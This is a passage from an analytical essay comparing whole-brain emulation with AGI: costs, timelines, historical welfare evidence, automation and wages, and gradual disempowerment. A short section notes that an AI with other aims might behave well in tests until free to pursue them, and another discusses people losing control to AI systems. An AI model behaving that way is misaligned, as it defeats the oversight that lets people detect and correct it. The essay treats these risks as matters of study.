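Growing neurons is the hardest step to speed up. Researchers would stimulate the cells, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Each measurement would cost $30–100, so a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed. More money would buy more cells but would not make them mature faster. Simulating the molecules in a synapse avoids the wait, but currently costs $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement. AI might find much cheaper algorithms, in which case researchers might need only one batch of real neurons to check the results. They could also run some experiments on mature tissue removed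 during surgery.

Chemical preparation limits the scan less than the essay implies. The essay allows several weeks for it, but the treatments it lists for a one-millimetre block take about 34 hours, and technicians could treat thousands of blocks at once. Imaging takes longer. A microscope as fast as ExA-SPIM and as sharp as LICONN, which nobody has built, would need about 16,000 years to image a human brain. Finishing in three months would take 64,000 of these microscopes, with components costing $3–6 billion in total. Manufacturers make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so someone would have to build the factories during the earlier steps.

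Some of the essay's figures are wrong. It allows 6.5 hours to image a block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of one. A whole block would take nine months on the same microscope, or about five days on the faster one. The essay also gives each block's expanded width as 16 centimetres, but sixteenfold expansion would make it 1.6, so the blocks in treatment at any time would fill about 27 litres, not 27 cubic metres. The imaging error matters more because it hides how much a quick scan depends on a microscope that doesn't exist.

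Testing could easily take longer than anything in the table. Slightly wrong update rules might cause no obvious trouble for months, and an emulation running at five times human speed would take ten weeks to live through a year. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if researchers later found that they had needed another molecular label, they would have to start again with a different brain. A careful team might want to emulate a monkey first. It seems more likely that human emulation would arrive a few years after superintelligence than seven months after, and an AI that only matched human researchers would need longer.

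Schons doubts that AI's gains will multiply across the whole process, because its dozens of steps depend on one another. If ten steps take a year each and AI makes eight of them a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over two years, which is less than a fivefold speedup. Schons adds that the work relies on lab skills that take years to learn, and that research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions. New discoveries could also make the job bigger. If a good model needed 200 molecular labels and each round of imaging showed five, researchers would have to image the brain 40 times, which would raise the imaging time from 16,000 microscope-years to 640,000.

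The two forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because Schons was writing about AI as an aid to research, while the essay assumes a superintelligence with billions of dollars to spend.

### What an hour of emulation would cost

Somebody would also have to pay for an emulation. Hanson expected investors to fund the first uploads because, without AI, uploads would be productive workers. After AGI, uploads would have to compete with AI for the same jobs.

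Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, so the 20,000 chips for one human emulation would cost $40,000 an hour. The essay compares this with the cost of a senior professional and the cost of the chips that run a leading AI model.

| Worker | Cost per hour of work |
|---|---|
| Senior professional | $200 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 |
| One running copy of an AI model, on 8–16 chips | $16–32 |

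The last row understates AI's advantage, because a model writes much faster than a person. At $10–30 per million tokens (pieces of text), a 2,000-word memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulation that spent three hours on it at human speed would cost $120,000. An AI may also write a lot of hidden text while planning and checking, but even a hundred times as much text would cost less than $10.

To match the professional's $200 at five times human speed, an emulation would have to run on 500 chips. Simpler neuron models wouldn't be enough by themselves, because synapses take up most of the memory. Five hundred H100s can hold less than two bits per synapse, which is far too few to store even the wiring.

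Cheaper memory would help more, if it were also fast enough. If memory prices halved every two and a half years, the rate Cotra assumed for computing, the necessary 40-fold fall would take about 13 years. AI would presumably get cheaper over the same period, so emulations that cost the same as today's wages might still be too expensive to employ.

An ordinary neural network trained to imitate an emulation could change the comparison. If it needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, it might run on one chip for $2 an hour. Running the emulation at five times human speed to record a year of its life as training data would cost about $70 million, and nobody knows how many years of recordings the network would need. The imitation would also have to compete with AI that companies had designed for the job.

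The most likely customers are therefore people who want a particular mind rather than cheap labour, and scientists who want to study the brain. Price would still matter to them, because running one emulated person continuously at normal speed would cost about $350 million a year.

### Would brain research speed up AI?

Sandberg and Bostrom thought partial success with emulation might help AI if researchers could run the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently as a general learning system. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* classifies 20 major advances in deep learning and credits neuroscience directly with two, the neural network itself and the convolutional networks that process images. It does not directly credit neuroscience with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

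The essay's guess is that neuroscience now contributes about 3% of AI progress. A $100 million investment in emulation would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, so the investment would bring AGI forward by less than a day. If neuroscience's contribution were 30% instead, the investment would still bring AGI forward by only about a week.

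An average over past neuroscience could mislead, however, because emulation research aims directly at the mechanisms that make people intelligent. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that some of these mechanisms are much easier to measure than others, so researchers would learn to copy parts of the brain long before they could copy all of it. AI developers could use those parts. Emulation researchers might also fill the gaps in their models with machine learning and end up with a system that behaves like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually becomes something else. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, similarly describes emulation before AGI as "desirable but unrealistic" because the work would reveal how the brain operates before anyone finished an emulation.

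How much a partial brain map would help AI development depends on which parts of the brain it covers. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, says that existing cubic-millimetre maps of cortex are not enough to guide AI development because they leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. Maps of those structures might help engineers design better reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour during training. Payne co-founded E11 Bio, which develops mapping technology, so he has an interest in this conclusion.

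A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives a more detailed reason to think brain maps would not speed up AI much. The commenter argues that the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so small studies can already reveal whatever a whole-brain map would show about it. Innate drives such as loneliness, by this argument, depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and scientists carefully characterise only about ten a year. Characterising them all at that rate would take centuries, and a complete map would help scientists choose which groups to study. The argument is plausible, but it relies on a theory of the cortex that neuroscientists have not settled.

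If AGI arrives within ten years, it will probably come before whole-brain emulation whichever side of the dispute is right, since even a complete mouse connectome may not exist by then.

### How emulation could still come first

Emulation could come first if governments stopped AI development for long enough. A halt starting now would have to last more than 20 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years, and less than a 1% chance of lasting until 2125, the neuroscientists' median date. Governments would also need to make an exception for emulation, because a limit on large clusters of chips, one of the easier ways to enforce a halt, would rule out a 20,000-chip machine for running one.

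A halt might instead begin after AGI but before anything much stronger. Emulation would then come second, but researchers could use the AGI to build it while more powerful AI remained off limits. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as the best case for funding emulation now. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful for safety at 10%, and the chance that a halt would then be politically possible at 10%, so the chance of both is 1%. These figures are guesses. The essay also estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about nine days, because AGI would redo most of the work.

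A much larger budget could do more. Emulation research receives perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. But the field has fewer than 500 specialists and new laboratories take years to staff, so it could not quickly spend even $1 billion well. According to the essay, there would be almost no benefit if AGI is less than five years away.

AI progress might also stall without a ban, perhaps because language models never learn to improve on the job as people do. Hanson's premise would then hold, and neuroscientists might have the decades they need. But AI researchers would be looking for a new approach, and the brain would be an obvious place to look. Progress on emulation would help them, so brain-inspired AI might still arrive before a faithful emulation of any person's brain.

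## Has technical progress made people better off in the past?

Bostrom's completion conjecture is about what people will be able to do, and doesn't imply that their lives will go better. A new technology gives people more options, but their welfare depends on which options they use, who benefits and what makes a life go well. People have been inventing things for thousands of years, so there is some historical evidence of how often new abilities have improved lives.

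### What makes someone better off

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money doesn't count, because it is only good for what it brings. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) follows the philosopher Derek Parfit in dividing theories of welfare into three families:

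- Hedonism: only pleasure and the absence of suffering make a life go well.
- Desire theories: a life goes well if the person gets what she wants, whether or not she enjoys it.
- Objective list theories: some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them.

These theories can disagree about the same invention. Suppose cheap printing lets a village girl learn to read about how people live elsewhere, and she grows restless and ends up slightly less happy than her mother was. A hedonist would say that reading made her worse off, while an objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good might say it made her better off. A desire theorist would have to compare what she now wants with what she gets.

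Nobody recorded most people's pleasures and desires before the twentieth century. Historians mostly use wages, heights and deaths instead, which matter on all three accounts of welfare but don't measure all of it.

### How population growth can cancel out an invention

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued in 1798 that population growth tends to use up any increase in the food supply. When food is plentiful, people marry earlier and more of their children survive. But the amount of land stays the same, so each extra worker adds less food than the last. Population stops growing when income per person falls back to subsistence, the level at which births equal deaths.

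As an example, take a valley whose yearly output, in thousands of rations, is

output = A × √L

where *L* is the number of people in thousands and *A* measures how good their farming methods are. One ration keeps one person alive for a year. A new plough then doubles *A* from 1 to 2.

| Stage | People | Rations produced | Rations per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plough | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
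| Just after | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2.0 |
| Population has doubled | 2,000 | 2,828 | 1.4 |
| Growth stops | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1.0 |

At 1% growth a year, the population would take about 140 years to quadruple, and longer if growth slowed as food ran short. Several generations would eat better than their ancestors, but eventually the valley would have four times as many people, all as poor as people were before the plough. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether it is good to create more lives, which philosophers dispute. Digital minds could go through the same process much faster, because people could copy them.

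*Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested Malthus's theory by comparing countries between the years 1 and 1500. It used when each society took up farming as a proxy for its technology level (Collins, *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology*). More advanced societies had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes, as the theory predicts. The population result is more convincing than the income result, because estimates of income in the year 1 involve a lot of guesswork.

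The theory fits Britain less well, because the country was escaping the Malthusian trap at about the time Malthus described it. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen 2021) finds that real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew on average from 1620 to 1770, and that by the eighteenth century workers in Britain and the Low Countries earned more than workers anywhere else in Eurasia. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, yet real wages were far higher at the end of the century than at the start.

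### The health of early farmers

Farming was probably the most important invention before industry, and many archaeologists have thought it made people less healthy. Early farmers ate a narrower diet and lived close to their animals and their own waste. Malnutrition and disease in childhood can stunt growth, so researchers use the height of skeletons as a rough measure of health.

*Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 2020 review, reports declining height in 14 analyses covering several continents, although height stayed the same or increased in some regions. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examines 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and describes stunted growth among the first farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

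DNA from ancient skeletons has weakened the case that farming made people worse off. Early European farmers often had different ancestors from the hunter-gatherers before them, so they may have been shorter partly for genetic reasons. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* compared the heights of 167 people with the heights their genes predicted. Early farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than predicted. The gap fell to 2.8 centimetres after also adjusting for ancestry, and a gap of that size could be due to chance. *Effects of ancestry, agriculture, and lactase persistence* (Micó Pérez, Oliart Caravatti and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of 659 people, found that early farmers were only modestly shorter than the people before them.

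Some of the decline also began too early for farming to have caused it. Western News' *Milk consumption increased ancient human body size, finds study* (2023) describes a comparison of 3,507 skeletons, which found that people across Eurasia and northeast Africa became smaller between 15,000 and 10,000 years ago. Farming began only towards the end of that period. The skeletons don't show that farming was a disaster for health everywhere, or that it made the first farmers healthier, even though it fed far more people.

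### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described English factory workers living in misery while their employers grew rich. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares growth in output per worker with growth in real wages in Britain.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

A 12% rise over 60 years is about 0.2% a year, so many people worked all their lives with hardly any improvement in pay. Meanwhile, profits' share of national income rose from about 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth.

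Allen thinks the pause was part of how the economy grew. The new machines made capital more valuable, which raised profits. Factory owners invested much of their profits in more machines, railways and buildings. By the middle of the century there was enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and after that wages rose along with output.

Some economic historians dispute this. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than Allen's figures show, which would make workers the main winners. Allen finds neither of Clark's estimates convincing. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that workers' buying power grew more slowly than output per worker but finds that labour's share of income changed little. This is possible if the goods workers made became cheaper compared with the goods they bought. A spinner's wage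 might buy far more yarn than before but hardly any more bread. Crafts attributes slow wage growth mainly to slow productivity growth.

Britain had steam engines and cotton mills for decades before most workers were much better off. This may be because the gains from technology went to the owners of capital for two generations, as Allen argues, or because the early gains were too small to make much difference, as Crafts argues.

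### Do institutions decide who gains?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology doesn't automatically benefit ordinary people. According to Seabright's (2024) review of the book, they think its effects depend on the social and institutional context in which people adopt it. Their examples, as summarised by Publishers Weekly, include medieval peasants, who gained little from better farming because lords and the Church took the extra output, and labourers in the first century of the Industrial Revolution, whose incomes did not rise. Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that societies can choose what kind of technology to develop, and should favour tools that make workers more useful over machines that replace them.

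A review from the libertarian Cato Institute objects that historians disagree about the Industrial Revolution. It cites Emma Griffin, who argues that ordinary workers benefited very early because industry offered them steady jobs. A labourer with the same daily wage is better off if he works all year instead of half of it, but an index of wage rates would not show this. Noahpinion's *Book review* finds the case for steering innovation away from automation unconvincing. The think tank CEPR agrees that power determines who gains but says the book doesn't take the idea far enough, because the rich also depend on political power for their share.

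The timing of British reforms is a problem for a purely political explanation. Real wages began to rise around 1840, but most working-class men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884. Workers had some influence before then through strikes, protests and early unions, but Allen's model explains the turning point without any change in their political power. Institutions probably matter more for benefits that people cannot buy individually, such as sewers and safe factories. The medieval example is also stronger than the industrial one, because lords could legally take peasants' crops instead of relying on the market to enrich them.

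### Child deaths and extreme poverty

The best evidence that progress has made people better off is that far fewer children die. Around 1800, more than 40% of the world's children died before age five. That share fell to about 9% in 1990 and under 4% in 2023. This is an enormous gain on all three accounts of welfare, because a child who dies at two loses nearly all the pleasures, achievements and friendships of a life, and her parents lose what they most wanted to keep.

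Extreme poverty has fallen too. The economic historian Michail Moatsos estimates that about three-quarters of people could not afford basic food, heating and shelter in 1820, compared with about a tenth in 2018. The number of people living on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's current threshold, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to about 800 million in 2025. Roughly as many people were extremely poor in 1820, when the world's population was only about 1.1 billion. Population has since grown more than sevenfold while the share in poverty has fallen, the opposite of what happens in the Malthusian valley.

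Technology is only part of the reason people are better off. China's economic reforms after 1978 led to much of the recent fall in poverty, largely with technology that richer countries already had. Vaccines and clean water save children only if somebody pays for them and delivers them, though no reform could have delivered vaccines before they were invented.

### Has growth made people happier?

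In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people reported being happier than poorer people, but that Americans on average had not become happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2022) explains this mainly by social comparison. People enjoy a pay rise because they now earn more than their neighbours, but the effect disappears if all their neighbours get the same rise. People may also get used to a higher income and start to want more.

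Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that happiness had usually risen with income over time, though the United States was an exception. They also argued that the best-known case, Japan, was misleading because the survey questions had changed. Reason's *More Money Does Buy More Happiness* reports that in 2012 they and Daniel Sacks found no income above which more money stopped mattering to happiness.

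The dispute continues partly because the two sides measure different things. In *The Easterlin Paradox*, O'Connor (2026) argues that happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so only trends over at least ten years, and preferably longer, can test the paradox. He and Easterlin also treat 13 formerly communist countries separately, because surveys there began after the economy had collapsed and captured only the recovery. This is reasonable, but in one of their two main datasets, the relationship between growth and happiness is flat only when those countries are excluded.

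O'Connor calls even their largest estimate small, because a country would have to grow one percentage point faster for about 100 years to gain one point of happiness. But a century of such growth would make the country 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) compared people at a single time, and a 2.7-fold difference in income went with a difference of only 0.4 points of happiness between individuals and about 0.75 between countries. The largest estimate is therefore not small for such an increase in income. O'Connor's better argument is that the separate estimates for rich and poor countries were not statistically significant.

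Oparina and colleagues used surveys that asked people in more than 150 countries, from 2009 to 2019, to rate their lives from 0 to 10. In low-income countries, happiness clearly tended to rise as the economy grew. With health, social support and similar factors held constant, their estimate implies that doubling national income raises the average rating by about 0.75 points. In rich countries, the corresponding estimate was about 0.2 points and was not statistically significant. The standard error is large enough to be consistent with anything from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.8, so the data don't rule out an effect there.

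O'Connor would object that eleven years is too short, and he finds no long-run relationship between growth and life satisfaction even in poor countries. In India, for example, life satisfaction stagnated despite strong economic growth. But holding health constant may hide some of the benefit of growth, since richer countries can afford better hospitals.

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, question whether happiness ratings can be compared across generations. People who feel better than their grandparents did might still give the same rating because they judge their lives by a higher standard, which Prati and Senik call "rescaling". They estimate rescaling by comparing how satisfied people said they were at the time with how satisfied people later remembered having been, allowing for errors of memory. After correcting for it, they find that Americans'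 well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

They admit that no study has yet separated rescaling from a real failure to feel better, so the correction is accurate only if rescaling is the right explanation. But uncorrected ratings can clearly miss important changes. Ukrainians gave about the same average rating in 2023 as in 2018, although Russia had invaded in between.

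There is also good evidence that people don't need high incomes to be content. *Happy without money*, a 2021 study of communities in two poor countries, found the highest life satisfaction where people used money least, at levels comparable to those in rich countries. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh et al., 2024) describes similar results. But surveys interview only the living, so a child's death never directly lowers the average. World life expectancy has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to about 73, so even if people were no happier from day to day, the average person would now have more than twice as long to be happy.

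### Rousseau and the techno-optimists

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a different objection in his *Discourse on the Sciences and Arts* (1750). The Academy of Dijon had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals, and he answered that it had corrupted them. In his view, learning encouraged vanity and luxury, and led people to value talent above virtue and hide their real feelings behind polite manners. He contrasted cultured Athens with austere Sparta and claimed that Egypt, Greece and Rome had all declined as their arts flourished.

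Rousseau was concerned with character, which figures on wages and child deaths don't measure. If virtue belongs on an objective list of what makes a life go well, people could become richer and healthier while losing something important. But his evidence is poor. He chose a few ancient societies, including Sparta, which depended on a large population of serfs whom its citizens terrorised. Even Rousseau didn't want to abolish science, and he ended by praising Bacon, Descartes and Newton.

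John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism* (2022), defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He considers five criticisms of it:

- Optimists may value the wrong things.
- People may adapt to each improvement and want more.
- Progress may be unsustainable.
- Optimism may be irrational.
- Technology may not be enough by itself.

Danaher concludes that strong techno-optimism is indefensible, but that a modest version, in which the outcome depends on what people do with technology, may be defensible.

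Königs points out that Danaher's definition requires technology to make the world good, not only better. The history of wages, health and poverty is much better evidence that technology has improved the world than that it has made the world good. Showing that good now outweighs bad would require adding up everything that matters in billions of lives, including the harm from new weapons. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* argues that technology has become so powerful over the last century that straightforward techno-optimism is out of date. A long record of gains is weaker evidence about an invention that could do more damage than any before it.

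The eradication of smallpox, one of the largest gains in human welfare, supports the modest claim that technology makes such gains possible but may not deliver them quickly. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, but smallpox still killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensive campaign to find and contain the remaining outbreaks. The last natural case occurred ten years later, about 180 years after Jenner's test.

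## Would emulation or AGI make people better off?

AGI could greatly improve people's lives by making expert work cheap, which would speed up medical progress and lower the price of most goods. Emulation could let a person's mind outlive her body. But either technology could eliminate the wages most people live on, and both could create minds that suffer.

### The case for large gains

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) is one of the best-known optimistic forecasts. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells AI, so he has a financial interest in the technology. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is better than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In biology, they would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. He expects them to make major discoveries at least ten times as fast as people do, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress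 into 5 to 10 years.

He reasons that a few discoveries, mostly ways to measure or alter living things, produce much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could often have made them sooner. For instance, they had known about CRISPR since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He doubts that AI could speed up biology a hundredfold, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

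His suggestion that people might live to 150 is less convincing. He calls this "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, and that gain can't be repeated once few children die. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Even a cure for every cancer would add only a few years to the average life, because most of the people it saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

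Amodei's "dream scenario" for poorer countries is economic growth of 20% a year, which would make an economy six times as large in a decade. He is less confident about this than about inventing new technologies. The history of smallpox supports his caution, since the last natural case came 180 years after the first vaccine.

Emulation could also let people survive accidents and disease. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that an upload could save backups and restart from the latest one if something destroyed its hardware. He called this near immortality for those who could afford it. At today's prices, the chips would cost about $350 million a year. People who think a copy of them would be a different person would gain much less, though they might still want to leave a copy for their families. Amodei thinks uploading is possible in principle, but he doesn't expect it within a decade of powerful AI.

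Even complete success could leave people with little to do. Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where machines can do everything that people need done. Paid work would disappear, and so would the practical reasons for many leisure activities. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug had the same effect, and parents might wonder whether a machine would raise their children better. Amodei replies that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and still enjoy swimming and games. That is a good answer for hobbies, but not for a doctor who loves her work because her patients need her. Still, lacking purpose would be much less bad than being poor or ill.

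### What copying does to wages

Hanson illustrates how copying could lower wages with an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough to have a life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour and she would be content with $5. She would keep agreeing to copies until the wage for all contract lawyers fell to about $5, even if every other lawyer refused to be copied.

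In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson divides an emulation's wage into three parts:

- the cost of the hardware that runs it
- the cost of training, divided by the number of trained copies
- whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job

If training costs $1 million and one emulation then works 50,000 hours, training adds $20 to its hourly cost. Spread across 10,000 copies, it adds a fifth of a cent. Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to at most about four times the cost of hardware once 1,000 people had been scanned and their copies were competing for jobs.

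Hanson thinks emulations would be poor but not miserable. They might work 12 hours a day, but they would never be hungry or ill, and they would relax in beautiful virtual surroundings. Ordinary humans would lose most jobs but could live comfortably on their investments, because the economy might double every few weeks. Econlib (2016), a critique of his book, agrees that biological humans would be immensely prosperous. That may be true on average, but it would not help people who have no investments.

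Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive well before AI can do what people do, which now looks unlikely. It also requires the hardware for an emulation to cost far less than the $40,000 an hour it would cost today. But companies could copy an AGI as easily as an emulation, and the copies would put the same pressure on human wages.

### Wages as automation nears completion

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages as depending on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. They divide all work into small tasks and assume that machines can do the simpler ones. Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but lowers them by crowding workers into the tasks that remain. Investment in more machines pushes wages back up by making the remaining human work scarce again.

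With the values they use in their simulations, output is

Y = 0.5 / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the amount of capital and *L* is the number of workers, set to 1. The formula holds as long as workers are scarce enough to do only the tasks that machines can't. The wage is the amount that a little more labour would add to output. The table applies the model to Korinek and Suh's starting economy and to three imaginary later ones, with output and wages both starting at 100.

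| Economy | Tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 61% | 4.6 | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| More automation, same capital | 80% | 4.6 | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| More automation, ten times the capital | 80% | 46 | 434 | 491 | 74% |
| Full automation, ten times the capital | 100% | 46 | 1,100 | 36 | 2% |

Automating 80% of tasks can cut wages by more than half or multiply them by five, depending on how much people have invested. When machines can do every task, more investment no longer raises wages, because an extra worker is worth only as much as an extra machine.

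If some tasks always remain unautomated, the speed of automation determines how wages grow in the long run. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, wages grow 2% a year if the share of unautomated tasks shrinks by 1% a year. They grow fastest, at 18% a year, if the share shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, wages fall to their minimum and stay there.

In a simulation by Korinek and Suh that reaches full automation in 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before machines can do every task. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves some tasks that are much harder to automate, and wages collapse but start growing again around year nine. Even with that recovery, the collapse would be a disaster for a worker with a mortgage. Korinek and Suh add that society could reserve jobs such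 as priest and judge for humans, and that enough of these jobs would keep wages rising.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that total wages will be at least as high after AGI as before it. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, but his argument is easy to check.

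The two results are compatible because computing power is the only kind of capital in Restrepo's model, and his economy before AGI has none. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage under full automation is exactly what a worker could produce with no capital. Real workers earn much more than that because they use lorries, factories and computers. A zone without AGI would need these too, and would have to compete with AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of many of them. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* is less hopeful, because people may not be able to build things like railways as fast as they can build AI hardware.

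American figures do not yet show anything like this. Output per hour has grown by roughly 2% a year in recent years, whereas Korinek and Suh's simulated economy grows 18% a year after full automation. Labour's share of income has also changed slowly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts it at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The share that goes to employees' pay and benefits alone has fallen since about 1970, but most of that decline came too long ago for today's AI to have caused it.

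### Ownership and transfers

Falling wages need not make people poorer if they receive income from the machines. In the last row of the table, restoring workers' original wage would take less than 4% of output, because output has grown elevenfold. In JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of lecture slides, Korinek similarly suggests using part of the extra output to compensate workers. Restrepo mentions that governments could do this by paying everyone an income, or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

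However, a government can tax only people and companies within its jurisdiction. A transfer in the United States would not help a garment worker in Bangladesh whose factory had closed, and Bangladesh might have no AI companies to tax. The owners might also resist being taxed. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei has warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and of the political influence they would bring. He and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they would decide who receives it.

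### Would people keep their influence?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could keep such transfers going. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who mostly obey the law without force. These needs have given governments reasons to educate people and let them vote. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to listen to its citizens.

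People could lose control of the economy without any AI rebelling. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. As AI companies grow richer, they can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative disempowerment", in which people remain rich but no longer control where the economy is going, from "absolute disempowerment", in which AI companies outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

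Culture could change in a similar way. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them, but it could survive if AIs kept spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney ended up in the training data for later models, and a few lines of text can now make some models from other companies imitate it. The personality could spread without a human community adopting it, though Sydney did little harm.

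*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair criticism, because a slow process gives voters years to notice and interrupt it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, whose company Mechanize works on automating jobs, complain more generally that people who predict an AI catastrophe offer no standard argument to answer. The complaint doesn't fit gradual disempowerment very well. Kulveit and colleagues set out their argument in six steps, and researchers could check, for example, whether governments that rely less on taxing workers also listen to them less.

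Evidence on how people fare when their work isn't needed is mixed. Retired people vote, own a lot of property and receive pensions without doing paid work, but they live in countries that still need other people's work. Some oil-rich monarchies pay their citizens generous benefits and give them little political power, whereas Norway grew rich from oil and stayed democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that people should secure their rights and their share of AI profits while governments still need them.

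### Selection against what people value

Competition could also change what digital minds are like. Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would bring back Darwinian selection of values, because they could reproduce as fast as factories could build their hardware. If 1% of uploads doubled their numbers every month and the rest never copied themselves, the first group would be a majority within seven months, and their descendants would probably also want to copy themselves.

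Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) considers how competition could eliminate play, art and friendship, which take time that a competitor could spend working. Uploads might also replace parts of their minds with specialised software that did the same job more efficiently. If consciousness turned out to be unnecessary for work, the economy could keep growing even after no conscious beings were left to benefit from it. Bostrom concluded that only global coordination could reliably prevent this.

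This argument works only if minds differ in ways that they pass on to their copies and nobody limits the copying. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could limit it, but would require surveillance that is hard to manage. For AGI, selection currently works through companies and their customers, who choose models much as breeders choose dogs. They might well prefer cheerful and helpful AIs, but they have little reason to care whether those AIs enjoy anything.

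### Conflict and loss of control

AGI might pursue aims that people don't share. Developers can reward a system for behaving well in tests, but a system with other aims could behave well until it was free to pursue them. A human emulation would at least start with human motives. This is only partly reassuring, because people with power have often treated others terribly.

Econlib's critique argues that humanlike minds are the greater danger, because humans would remain in charge of robot-like AIs, whereas emulations would probably do terrible things to the first humans they dealt with. Emulations might live through years in a single day, so a small risk in each of their generations would add up fast. At 1,000 times human speed, a 25-year generation would last nine days, and a 1% risk of war per generation would amount to a 33% risk per year. The 1% is only an illustration, and today's hardware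 could not run an emulation anywhere near that fast.

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. All the world's AI chips could now run only about 2,000 human emulations. If the first emulation came after computing had become a thousand times cheaper, the same spending could put two million to work almost at once.

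They also think the safety of emulation depends a lot on computer security. If owners can protect their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer still. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise international politics, and openness might make matters worse. Emulations could be stolen too, and Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

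### The welfare of digital minds

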